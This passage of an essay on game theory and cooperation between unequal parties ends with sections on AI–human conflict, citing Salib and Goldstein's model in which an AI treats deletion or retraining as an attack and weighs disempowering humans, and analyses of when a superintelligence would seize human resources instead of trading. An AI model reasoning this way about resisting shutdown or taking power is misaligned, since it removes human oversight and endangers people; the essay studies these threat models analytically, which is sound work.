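| Chance of another round | Value of the relationship to Ann | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | Less than the average temptation of 10, so Ann defects even without looking |
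| 0.8 | 15 | Ann is reliable only if she doesn't look |
| 0.95 | 60 | More than the largest temptation of 30, so Ann is reliable even if she looks |

In the last row, the partnership is worth more to a calculating business partner than any single deal he could steal, which is why nobody minds that he calculates. The middle row covers the ill friend. In most months Ann gives up little to spend time with Bob, but one month he needs nursing day and night, and that is when she would gain most by leaving.

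Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance of Ann looking, Bob does better by paying attention to whether she looks. This is their reply to the objection that Bob has no reason to leave a partner who looked and then cooperated, since she has done him no harm. A gloomier equilibrium, in which Ann always defects and Bob always leaves, also exists whatever the numbers are.

The players don't need to work any of this out. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, as they would by natural selection or imitation. The researchers started the simulations from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies at each of 50 values of *a*. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, and others settled on permanent defection or a mixture that included cooperators who look.

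### Do people reward those who don't calculate?

Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read short stories about someone who returned a lost wallet. Readers judged those who returned it without hesitating more favourably than those who hesitated first, although the owner got the wallet back either way. In another experiment, subjects cooperated more with people who had helped a third party while believing that nobody would have a chance to repay them.

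In 2016, Jillian Jordan and colleagues, including Hoffman and Nowak, tested whether people help without calculating the cost so that others will trust them. In two experiments, subjects could help somebody at a cost to themselves. In one, they could choose whether to find out the exact cost first, and in the other, the researchers recorded how long they took to decide. In both, subjects were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Other players trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers were more trustworthy.

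People calculate less before helping when others are watching, which makes it harder to argue that their motives are pure, since some of them must be pretending. But helping without calculating was still an informative signal of trustworthiness, because if most people who did it had been faking, the other players would have had little reason to keep trusting them.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank offered a related explanation in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Ann would like to promise Bob that she will stay if he falls ill, but if she only does what benefits her, he knows she will leave. On Frank's account, as Hoffman and colleagues describe it, love solves this problem. If Ann loves Bob, she can't bring herself to leave, and he can see that, so he can safely build a life with her.

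Critics replied that evolution could just as well produce people who are sincerely in love today and leave tomorrow. The envelope game makes a weaker assumption, that people can't secretly check what they would give up by cooperating. This is plausible because others tend to notice the checking. It takes time and often involves asking questions, and deliberation widens the pupils. Suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship because it reveals such checking, whatever the agreement contains.

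Hoffman and colleagues concede that the evidence so far fits both accounts. Other studies have found that the emotions related to love are visible and hard to fake, and that partners rely on them. But nobody has ruled out that a person can display love while quietly keeping track of what they give up for it.

### Caring because caring pays

The envelope game rewards Ann for leaving the envelope sealed, whatever her reason. She might have calculated once that never looking is the best policy, but she still has to keep to it in the month when Bob is ill, when a second calculation might come out differently. If she cares about Bob for his own sake, she is less likely to want to know the number.

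Hoffman and colleagues conclude that "authentic altruism" is possible, meaning that people can help without expecting a reward and would be willing to help even if there were none. Altruists sometimes suffer badly as a result, and a few die. But people trust them more, and on average the benefits of that trust can outweigh the harm. Selection can therefore favour caring about a friend for his own sake, because people who do so fare better over a lifetime than people who calculate what they will gain.

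A motive that evolved in this way may still respond to circumstances. Hoffman and colleagues expect love to withstand a single large temptation but not a permanent change in the temptations a person faces, so someone who becomes unexpectedly successful may fall out of love. This leaves the retired mechanic's position uncertain, because his hands will not recover.

Caring about a partner benefits an agent only if others can detect it. If Bob couldn't tell whether Ann had opened the envelope, she could look every time, cooperate when it held a 5 and defect when it held a 30. He would do better to leave at the start, and a woman who really did care about him would lose him too. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, found that not looking can make someone a more attractive partner even if the two will interact only once.

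Partners must also be free to choose. Ann gains from being trustworthy because Bob stays with her if he trusts her and leaves if he doesn't. If he had to stay whatever she did, defecting would earn her 10 a round on average, while cooperating would earn her 3, and she could open every envelope in front of him without losing him. Bob would lose 20 each time she defected. He might see that she doesn't care about him, but he couldn't do anything about it.

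## What happens to cooperation when power is unequal?

When Ann and Bob swap goods every month, Ann stays honest because if she cheated, she would no longer get Bob's goods. The better she can do without him, the less that loss would hurt her. Suppose that she can do better without Bob than he can without her, that this gap never changes, and that both of them know about it.

If the swaps end, Bob earns 1 a month and Ann earns her outside option *O*. With the usual payoffs, the earlier formula for partners who can leave implies that Ann stays honest only if her discount factor is at least 2/(5 − *O*). If she learns to make some of the goods herself and her outside option rises from 1 to 2.5, the discount factor she needs rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If both players have a discount factor of 0.7 and Ann's outside option is 2.5, honesty is worth 10 to her and cheating about 10.8, so she cheats. Bob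 would rather continue, because honesty is worth 10 to him and cheating only about 7.3, but the swaps need both players.

If Ann's outside option reaches 3, she earns as much alone as she did with Bob, so no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation on equal terms fails when the strong do as well without the weak as with them. The formula doesn't include Ann's general strength, so she could be much richer than Bob and still deal honestly with him, provided nobody else made what he sends.

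Bob may save the trade by accepting worse terms, such as the lopsided pattern in which Ann sends her goods only every other month. Ann then averages 4, which is better than the 3 she could earn alone, and Bob averages 1.5, which is better than he would do if they exchanged only empty boxes. But Bob will not accept an average below 1 a month, so Ann can average at most 4⅓. If she can earn more than that alone, Bob cannot keep her on any terms he would accept. So as Ann's outside option improves, Bob's terms get worse before he loses the trade altogether.

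### When some inequality helps

People also differ in how much they have to contribute and in how much good their contributions do. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies both differences in one game. Each round, every player receives an income and decides how much of it to contribute to a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and then divides the pot equally. With two players, productivity lies between 1 and 2, so each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the pair.

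If both players have a productivity of 1.6, each token in the pot returns 0.8 to each of them, so the contributor loses 0.2. When the rich player has 75 tokens and the poor one has 25, the rich player saves 15 by keeping everything, but loses 20 in the next round if the poor player responds by keeping everything too. She contributes only if her discount factor is at least 0.75. With 50 tokens each, a player saves 10 and risks losing 40, so a discount factor of 0.25 is enough. With 80 and 20, the rich player saves 16 and risks losing 16, so she won't contribute everything, however patient she is.

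Hauser and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of repeated public goods games, full cooperation is never an equilibrium when one player has nearly all the income, because the others have too little to withhold if that player stops contributing.

A moderate gap in income can help cooperation, though, if the players also differ in productivity. A player whose productivity is 1.3 loses 0.35 on every token she contributes, while a player whose productivity is 1.9 loses only 0.05, so the less productive player is more tempted to keep her tokens. Moving some of her income to her partner leaves her with less to keep and gives the partner more to withhold if she doesn't contribute.

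To test this, the researchers recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. The table shows the five versions of the game. The thresholds follow from the condition in the paper, and the surplus is a pair's payoffs minus its income.

| Version | Incomes | Productivities | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share of income contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
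| Unequal incomes | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Richer player more productive | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Richer player less productive | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Contributions were lowest in the version where theory rules out full cooperation, but people still contributed nearly half their income. Part of the reason they didn't contribute more seems to be that players disagreed about what counted as a fair match. Hauser and colleagues found that in 12.4% of the rounds in that version, both players contributed 25 tokens, which was all of the poorer player's income and a third of the richer player's. Overall, the poorer player contributed 62.9% of her income and the richer player 39.7%.

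Dividing income unequally can help a group produce more but leave its weakest member with very little. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of dividing income. One keeps full cooperation possible at the lowest discount factor, meaning when players give the least weight to future payoffs, and the other produces the most for the group. Both give more income to more productive players, but the second is generally more unequal and sometimes gives the least productive player nothing. In a simulated group of three with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the total payoff was highest when the players received 65%, 35% and 0% of the income, respectively.

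That third player would still receive a third of the pot, because the rules divide it equally. The two productive players can't form a pot of their own. If they could, they would have no reason within the game to share it with him.

### Avoiding the bullies

The players in these experiments could not change partners or take each other's tokens by force. *Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates twenty agents who can fight and who have a fixed order of strength. In every round, each agent visits another, and the two contest a resource. Each chooses to be aggressive or to give way.

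- If both give way, they share the resource and get 0.6 each.
- If only one is aggressive, that agent gets 1 and the other gets 0.4.
- If both are aggressive, the stronger gets an amount *f* and the weaker gets nothing.

The agents learn by repeating whatever has worked well. If strength makes no difference, they settle on a convention that avoids fights, such as hosts always letting visitors take the larger share. The visitor does better in any single meeting, but all the agents are sometimes visitors, so they all get the advantage at times.

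Strength starts to matter when *f*, the strongest agent's payoff from fighting an aggressive opponent, reaches 0.4, which is its payoff from giving way. Above that point, the strongest agent does best by always being aggressive, both as host and as visitor. The outcome then depends on whether the agents can choose whom to meet.

When agents meet at random, more of the stronger ones become bullies as *f* rises. The convention collapses when *f* reaches about 0.7. The stronger half of the population is then always aggressive, and the weaker half always gives way.

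When agents can choose whom to visit, they stop visiting hosts who fight and beat them. Most of the population then keeps the convention however large *f* is. At most about a fifth of the agents are aggressive both at home and away, and the weaker agents end up earning more than the stronger ones because they attract more visitors. Unlike the children in the playground, who had to join forces to restrain the strongest child, these agents never communicate or form a coalition. Each goes where it has done well before. In a further version, where strength depends on past earnings, bullies without visitors eventually lose their rank too.

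This protection is limited. Agents can't turn visitors away, so a bully still visits whom it likes and takes the larger share. The others can only refuse to visit the bully, which deprives it of some of its income. Being visited also does limited harm, since a host who gives way still gets 0.4. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that they assume bullies don't interfere with the rest of the game. A bully that could stop weaker agents from visiting each other, or take everything they had, would not need their visits.

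### Taking the larger share of a joint gain

A player can also exploit a partner without driving him away. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of rules for doing this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes their first step, a proof that a player who considers only the previous round can force a straight-line relationship between the two players' average payoffs. An *extortionate strategy* uses this control to ensure that whenever the partner gains, the extortioner gains more.

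Here is an example with the usual payoffs. Ann cheats in the first round. After that, she cooperates with a probability that depends on the round before:

- 69.2% if both cooperated
- 53.8% if she cheated and Bob cooperated
- 0% if Bob cheated

If Bob always cheats, they soon earn 1 each. If he cooperates more often, his average rises, but for every point he gains above 1, Ann gains three. If he always cooperates, Ann cooperates in about 64% of the rounds. She then averages 3.73 and he averages 1.91, which is the most he can earn as long as she sticks to her rule. He would earn 3 with an honest partner.

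Ann has no more power than Bob in this game. He could follow the same rule, and if both did, each would get 1. She gets the larger share only because he is the one who adjusts. A real person in Bob's position might refuse to adjust, even if refusing left him worse off.

Many people refuse to cooperate with an extortioner. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate. Others were generous, meaning that they rewarded cooperation but never earned more than their partners. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous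 programs did. Students also lost money by refusing. Against the harsher extortionate program, a 10% cut in a student's cooperation lowered the program's payoff by 2.9 cents a round and the student's own by 1.1 cents.

Sixty rounds may have been too few for the students to discover that giving in would earn them more. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) varied the length of the game and whether people knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortion beat generosity only when people played 500 rounds and knew they faced a computer. Under those conditions the extortionate program averaged 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26, and people's cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. People who played 500 rounds without knowing that they faced a machine kept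 resisting, so slow learning does not fully explain the resistance. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person.

People also try to extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that players succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

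### When only one side can leave

All these players had the same options as their opponents. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) gave one person more options than the others. In each group, a "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two other students at once. Some groups also had a spare student, who sat out and earned nothing. Every ten rounds, the double player, and only the double player, could replace one of the other two with the spare student.

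The researchers counted double players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still left those partners better off cooperating. Only 1 of the 17 double players without the power to replace people met this definition, compared with 13 of the 29 who had that power. Those 13 earned 27.1 cents per game, while their partners earned 16.1. The other 16 double players with that power earned 22.1 cents, as did their partners.

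In the 2014 experiment, a student could hurt the extortioner by refusing to cooperate without losing his own place in the game. Here, refusing could get him replaced. Partners who cooperated half the time or less had a 51% chance of being replaced at each opportunity, compared with 17% for the rest. Few partners tried to stand up to an extortioner. Most who did were soon replaced, and many of those replaced seem to have regretted their early defiance.

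In the simulation of bullies, every agent was free to choose partners, and this freedom protected the weak. Here it helped the strong exploit them, because the strong had less to lose when a partnership ended. A double player who dropped a partner had a willing substitute at once, while the dropped partner earned nothing for at least ten rounds.

Even so, 16 of the 29 double players with this power didn't extort. Nearly all double players said afterwards that they knew they held the better position, so most of the 16 had probably noticed they could extort. The payoffs gave them no reason to hold back, which suggests that some of them cared about treating people fairly, or at least about seeing themselves as fair.

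### Unequal partners in nature

A *mutualism* is a relationship between two species in which both benefit. In many mutualisms one partner is much stronger than the other, so we can use them to test whether the stronger partner spares the weaker one only while it has something to lose. They are poor evidence of how often the strong spare the weak, though, because we can no longer study partnerships in which the stronger species wiped out the weaker one.

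**Legumes and bacteria.** Beans, peas and clover house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules on their roots. The bacteria fix nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with sugars. Bacteria that take the sugars without fixing nitrogen have more energy for their own growth. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues stopped the bacteria in some soybean nodules from fixing nitrogen by replacing the nitrogen around them with argon. The plants let less oxygen into those nodules, and the bacteria inside multiplied less. A plant can restrict one nodule because it has many others, but a single nodule has no comparable power over the plant. The bacteria are safe because the plant needs the nitrogen they fix. When a farmer spreads nitrogen fertiliser, the plant needs them less and forms fewer nodules.

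**Cleaner fish and their clients.** On coral reefs, small cleaner wrasse eat parasites off much larger fish, some of which could swallow them. The cleaners, though weaker, are the ones tempted to cheat, because they prefer the client's nourishing mucus to its parasites. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter found that cheated clients that range over a wide area go to a different cleaner next time, while those whose small territory contains only one cleaner chase it. Cleaners rarely cheat predators. They also tend to serve wide-ranging clients before local ones, which will still be there later, so clients that can go elsewhere get better service. A predator has reason to spare a cleaner as long as it has parasites and expects to come back. It would lose that reason if it had no parasites, or if it was hungry enough to value one small meal above many future cleanings.

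**Geladas and wolves.** In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of grazing monkeys called geladas and usually ignore the infants, which they could easily kill. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that wolves caught a rodent in 67% of their attempts among geladas, against 25% elsewhere. The monkeys may flush rodents out of the grass or make the wolf harder to notice. The benefit to the geladas is less clear, though wolves might keep other predators away. If rodents became scarce, a wolf would have less to lose by eating an infant, but it would still face the adults. When one wolf did seize an infant, the herd attacked it until it let go, then kept it from coming back. The threat from the adults may therefore restrain the wolves as much as the rodents do.

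Honeybees supply honey and pollinate crops, and in return beekeepers house them, feed them in bad seasons and treat them for mites. Beekeepers could easily destroy their colonies, and for a long time they often did, even though they needed bees. Those who kept bees in straw baskets commonly killed a colony with burning sulphur to get at the honey. Hives with removable frames, which came into use in the 1850s, let beekeepers take the honey and leave the colony alive, so a living colony became worth more to them than a dead one.

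People give this care only where it is useful to them. It goes to colonies rather than individual bees, and most of the world's roughly 20,000 bee species get none. It would also shrink if people found another way to pollinate their crops. Some almond trees can already pollinate themselves, and growers who plant them rent fewer hives.

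## Will a party that grows stronger keep its bargains?

An almond grower who needs fewer bees can rent fewer hives without breaking a promise, but people who grow stronger have often made promises while they were weaker. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined an objector, the "Foole", who thinks that everyone has to look after himself. The Foole therefore sees no reason to keep a covenant (an agreement under which somebody has to perform later) once he would gain by breaking it.

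Hobbes limited his reply to cases in which the other party has already performed, or in which a government can force both to perform. He granted that a cheat may do well, but thought this would be luck, and that a reasonable person acts on what he can expect. He argued that nobody can survive in a dangerous world without allies. If a man thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies, they will accept him only by mistake, and he can't count on their making one.

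This reply assumes that everyone needs allies and that no cheat can rely on staying hidden. Hobbes thought people were equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. A singleton needs no allies, so the reply gives it no reason to keep its word. Hobbes seems to have accepted this, since he wrote elsewhere in *Leviathan* that there would be no reason for a man with irresistible power not to rule by it.

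### Being the kind of person who keeps promises

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier answered the Foole differently. He compared two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* cheats whenever she can gain by it. A *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier assumed that people can often, though not always, tell which kind they are dealing with.

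Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who keep their word to people they recognise as their own kind, and half are straightforward maximisers, who always cheat. Strangers meet once to swap goods by post. Each gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and swap honestly; otherwise both cheat. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time, and otherwise both cheat. The constrained maximisers then average 2.6 with each other and 0.8 with the rest, or 1.7 overall. The straightforward ones average 1.8 with constrained maximisers and 1 with each other, or 1.4 overall, so the constrained maximisers do better. If they were fooled 40% of the time, they would average 1.6 overall and the straightforward maximisers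 would do better, with 1.8.

Hobbes argues that a cheat has to worry about what happens once others discover what he did, while Gauthier argues that people may see what he is like beforehand and refuse to deal with him. Both arguments assume that the cheat needs other people. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and others who have nothing to offer in return. His argument may give a growing party a reason to keep an old bargain, but no reason to make a new one with somebody it no longer needs.

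Growth also makes a party's disposition harder to judge. Bob can see that Ann is trustworthy today, while she needs him, but he has to guess what she will be like in ten years, when she no longer needs him. Even software agents that can read each other's code would need some assurance that the code won't change.

### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why the two sides sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides want fails because one of them can't bind itself to keep it later.

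Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 100, of which 10 arrives today and 90 later. They can fight over all of it now, or share today's part and fight or bargain over the rest later. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. One side is growing weaker, and both sides know that it has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight now but only a 0.2 chance later.

If the declining side fights now, it expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. If it waits, the rising side can give it at most the 10 that falls due today. Fighting later would be worth only 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8 to the declining side, so the rising side will have no reason to offer it more than 8 then. Peace is therefore worth at most 18 to the declining side, less than the 50 it expects from fighting now.

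| | Declining side gets | Rising side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 50 | 30 |
| Peace, with the rising side setting the later terms | 18 | 82 |
| A binding promise of a 60–40 split | 60 | 40 |

Both sides would prefer the binding promise to a fight. The rising side may offer it sincerely, but once it is stronger, it will gain by giving 8 instead of the 50 it still owes. The declining side expects this and attacks now. The rising side therefore gets 30 instead of the 40 it could have had, because it was going to grow stronger.

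The result holds even if the rising side doesn't drive the hardest possible bargain. Fighting later would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 to the rising side, so it would never accept less than 62 of the remaining 90. The declining side could therefore get at most 10 today and 28 later, a total of 38, which is still less than 50.

Whether the declining side fights depends on how fast power shifts and how much the rising side can give it in advance. If half the prize were available today, the rising side could give that entire half to the declining side, which would then have no reason to fight. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of bargaining failure that scholars had treated separately.

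When the inequality between Ann and Bob was fixed, Bob could save the trade by accepting worse terms. Here the party that will become weaker is still the stronger one, and it may prefer to use its strength before losing it. Thucydides explained the Peloponnesian War this way, by Athens' growing power and Sparta's alarm at it.

### Treaties and battles in North America

Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked in *Raid or Trade?* why settlers and Native Americans came to fight more often if both sides preferred a settlement to violence. As The American Conservative summarises their model, the choice depends on how difficult fighting is compared with negotiating. Better weapons on one side make fighting easier, while negotiation is easier when land rights are clear and other tribes recognise them.

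The economists found that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but that there were more battles than treaties over the next three decades. This account comes from a *New York Times* column by John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. The International Center for Law & Economics, in its summary of *Raid or Trade?*, dates the end of the more peaceful period to about 1830.

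Tierney's column links the change to the standing army that the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to seek a peaceful solution. Once there was a standing army, the people who wanted the land no longer had to do the fighting. Anderson went further in a book reviewed by the Independent Institute, arguing that wars increased after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight. If he was right, some of the violence came from the army's interests and not just from its superior strength.

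A count of treaties shows how often the parties signed agreements, but not whether they signed freely or kept them. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied the treaties' terms and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. A purchase at a price the buyer forced down looks like peaceful trade in the data.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object that a choice between raiding and trading leaves out most of this coercion. Their model has four steps:

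1. The settlers choose how much violence to use before negotiating. This includes threats, and settlement that drives away game and spreads disease.
2. The Indigenous people choose how strongly to resist.
3. The settlers offer a payment for the land.
4. The Indigenous people accept, or refuse and face a war.

The settlers in this model use violence to make the land cheaper, even when the two sides then reach an agreement. When activists make it easier for the Indigenous people to resist, the settlers use less violence and pay more for the land.

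Other factors in the model could explain why battles became more common as settlement moved west. Settlers can buy out a people more easily if that people depends on the settlers' economy, and they use more violence at the start against a people with closer ties to its land. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo suggest that western peoples may have been less dependent on the settlers, in which case battles could have increased even without a change in military strength.

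The data don't fit the example of the divided prize very well, because in that example the declining side fights early, while it still has a good chance of winning. In North America most of the fighting came later, when the settlers were much stronger. Native nations may not have foreseen how quickly the settler population would grow, or may have been unable to unite in time. So the counts are better evidence that a rising party turns to force as force becomes easier to use than that a declining party strikes first. Wood's result suggests that the rising party also demanded better terms when it did negotiate.

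### Property and contracts for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether the law could keep humans and AI systems from fighting. They consider AI systems that can plan, have goals that partly conflict with ours, and are roughly as capable as humans, so neither side can be sure of winning.

Under present law such a system would be somebody's property. Its owner could delete or retrain it, and the police would side with the owner if it resisted. Salib and Goldstein count deletion or retraining as an attack on the AI, because either would prevent it from achieving its goals. The AI can attack too, by permanently disempowering humans. The payoffs in their model are a thousand times those of the postal swap. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI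 with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

A contract not to attack could not be enforced if either side broke it and won, because there would be no court left for the loser to go to, and the loser might not survive.

Another option is to give the AI a right not to be deleted while making it work for humans. For this to bring peace, the AI must get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. They could divide 5,000 into 1,500 and 3,500, for example. If a lone attacker could gain only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. The right would also be a gift from humans, so the AI would expect them to take it back when it became burdensome.

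Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. Each exchange benefits both sides and is small enough for a court to enforce. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than either could have gained by attacking.

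In this total, the last exchange counts as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only of very patient parties. With a discount factor δ, even an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the whole series is worth 3,000, and attacking is better. Their numbers are only illustrative, and if the parties trade many times a day, a discount factor above 0.9994 per exchange may be realistic. But an AI that sees even a one in a thousand chance of being shut down before each new exchange would have a discount factor of at most 0.999, which is too low.

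Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, as hunting hares does in the stag hunt. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to trade too. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. Humans could exploit weak systems instead, so sharing the gains with them would be a sign of sincerity.

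They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the general idea more plausible, but they don't show what happens when one side is rapidly outgrowing the other.

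### What if one side keeps growing?

The payoffs in this model stay the same, but AI systems may keep getting stronger. Humans would then be the declining side and have a reason to attack before it is too late. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, report a related argument by Wolfhart Totschnig that even a short period in which humans and AI are vulnerable to each other could push them into war.

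Salib and Goldstein agree that this problem undermines a right not to be deleted. They think rights to trade avoid it because trade makes both sides richer. But making the total larger doesn't determine how it will be divided. In the example of the divided prize, the declining side needs to expect at least 40 later for peace to be worth as much as fighting now, but by then its threat to fight will be worth only 8. Trade solves the problem only if the stronger side will still have to pay for something it can't easily take or make itself.

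Salib and Goldstein think human labour could remain valuable even if AI became better than people at every task. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But an AI short of energy would have a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive.

One objection is that rights are worth something only while somebody can enforce them. Salib and Goldstein answer that law influences the many individuals whose actions add up to what humanity does. Game theory won't persuade a judge to enforce an AI's contract, but she probably will enforce it if the law requires her to. They add that even if law couldn't change anyone's incentives, it could show each side that the other intends to cooperate, which may be enough to get both to cooperate in a stag hunt.

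This is a good answer to the worry that humans would ignore the rights, but it is less reassuring about an AI that has become too powerful for the courts to control. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing, and needed nothing from them, would have no reason to cooperate, regardless of the law. Courts can enforce the small contracts only as long as both sides gain more from trading than from overthrowing the courts.

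The rights might help an AI to reach that point, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that their model predicts conflict anyway if AIs have no rights, so at worst the rights postpone it. They admit that humans might have no hope of winning the later conflict. They would therefore forbid AI systems to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and they suggest that humans prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacks. These measures could slow the shift in power and ensure that an AI would still lose a lot by attacking. But the legal duties have the same weakness as the rights, because a fine deters an AI only while a court can collect it.

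Whether a party keeps its bargains also depends on who bears the loss when trade ends. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took all their property. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, and the country lost much of its commercial class. Portugal as a whole would have been better off leaving the merchants alone, but the Inquisition kept what it seized, and the king and the nobility could do little to stop it.

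## When does self-interest stop the strong from destroying the weak?

Suppose a strong agent answers to no court, has promised nothing and doesn't care what happens to the weak. It may still leave them alive and working if it gains more from their work than it would from destroying them. People often take an old result in economics to guarantee that it will.

### Hot dogs and buns

By David Ricardo's law of *comparative advantage*, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two invented countries. The table shows how many hours of work each country needs to make each product.

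| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in total, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20, or 50 in total. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it spends 16 hours making 60 buns and 9 making 15 hot dogs, or 25 in total. Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs and makes no buns. Both countries have the same food as before, but Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

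Trade can benefit both countries because Freedonia gives up more buns to make a hot dog than Sylvania does. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain if they trade at any rate in between, such as two buns for a hot dog.

The law still holds if Freedonia becomes a hundred times faster at making both goods. Freedonia would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog, so the same swap would still save Sylvania five hours. But it would save Freedonia only 36 seconds. If dealing with Sylvania took a minute, Freedonia would do better to make its own hot dogs.

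### What the law takes for granted

Ricardo's law of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this is the right comparison only if each party can choose to be left alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, the other country in Ricardo's example, he should still have each people make whatever it gives up the least to make. But the law gives him no reason to let the Portuguese keep any of what they produce.

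Freedonia could do the same. If it takes 15 hot dogs from Sylvania and gives nothing back, it needs 8 hours to make its buns and 9 to make the rest of its hot dogs, or 17 in total. Compared with working alone, trading saves Freedonia one hour and stealing saves it nine.

Even when trade benefits both sides, the strong party can gain more by taking the weak party's resources. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, he saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules he used, it could make 500 videos.

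Suppose the person makes a hundred videos a day, using a million joules. A day's trade then saves the AI 1,000 joules. If the AI would lose only that day's trade by trying and failing to seize his energy, it gains on average by trying if its chance of success is above one in a thousand. (The essay gives one in fifty thousand, which doesn't follow from its numbers.) So the AI prefers trade to no trade, but this gives the person very little protection.

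The law of comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the weak can live on what they earn. A horse will always have a comparative advantage over a tractor at some task, but as Yudkowsky notes, that work may be worth less than the hay the horse needs to live. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* writes that the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since risen to about 6.65 million because people enjoy riding them.

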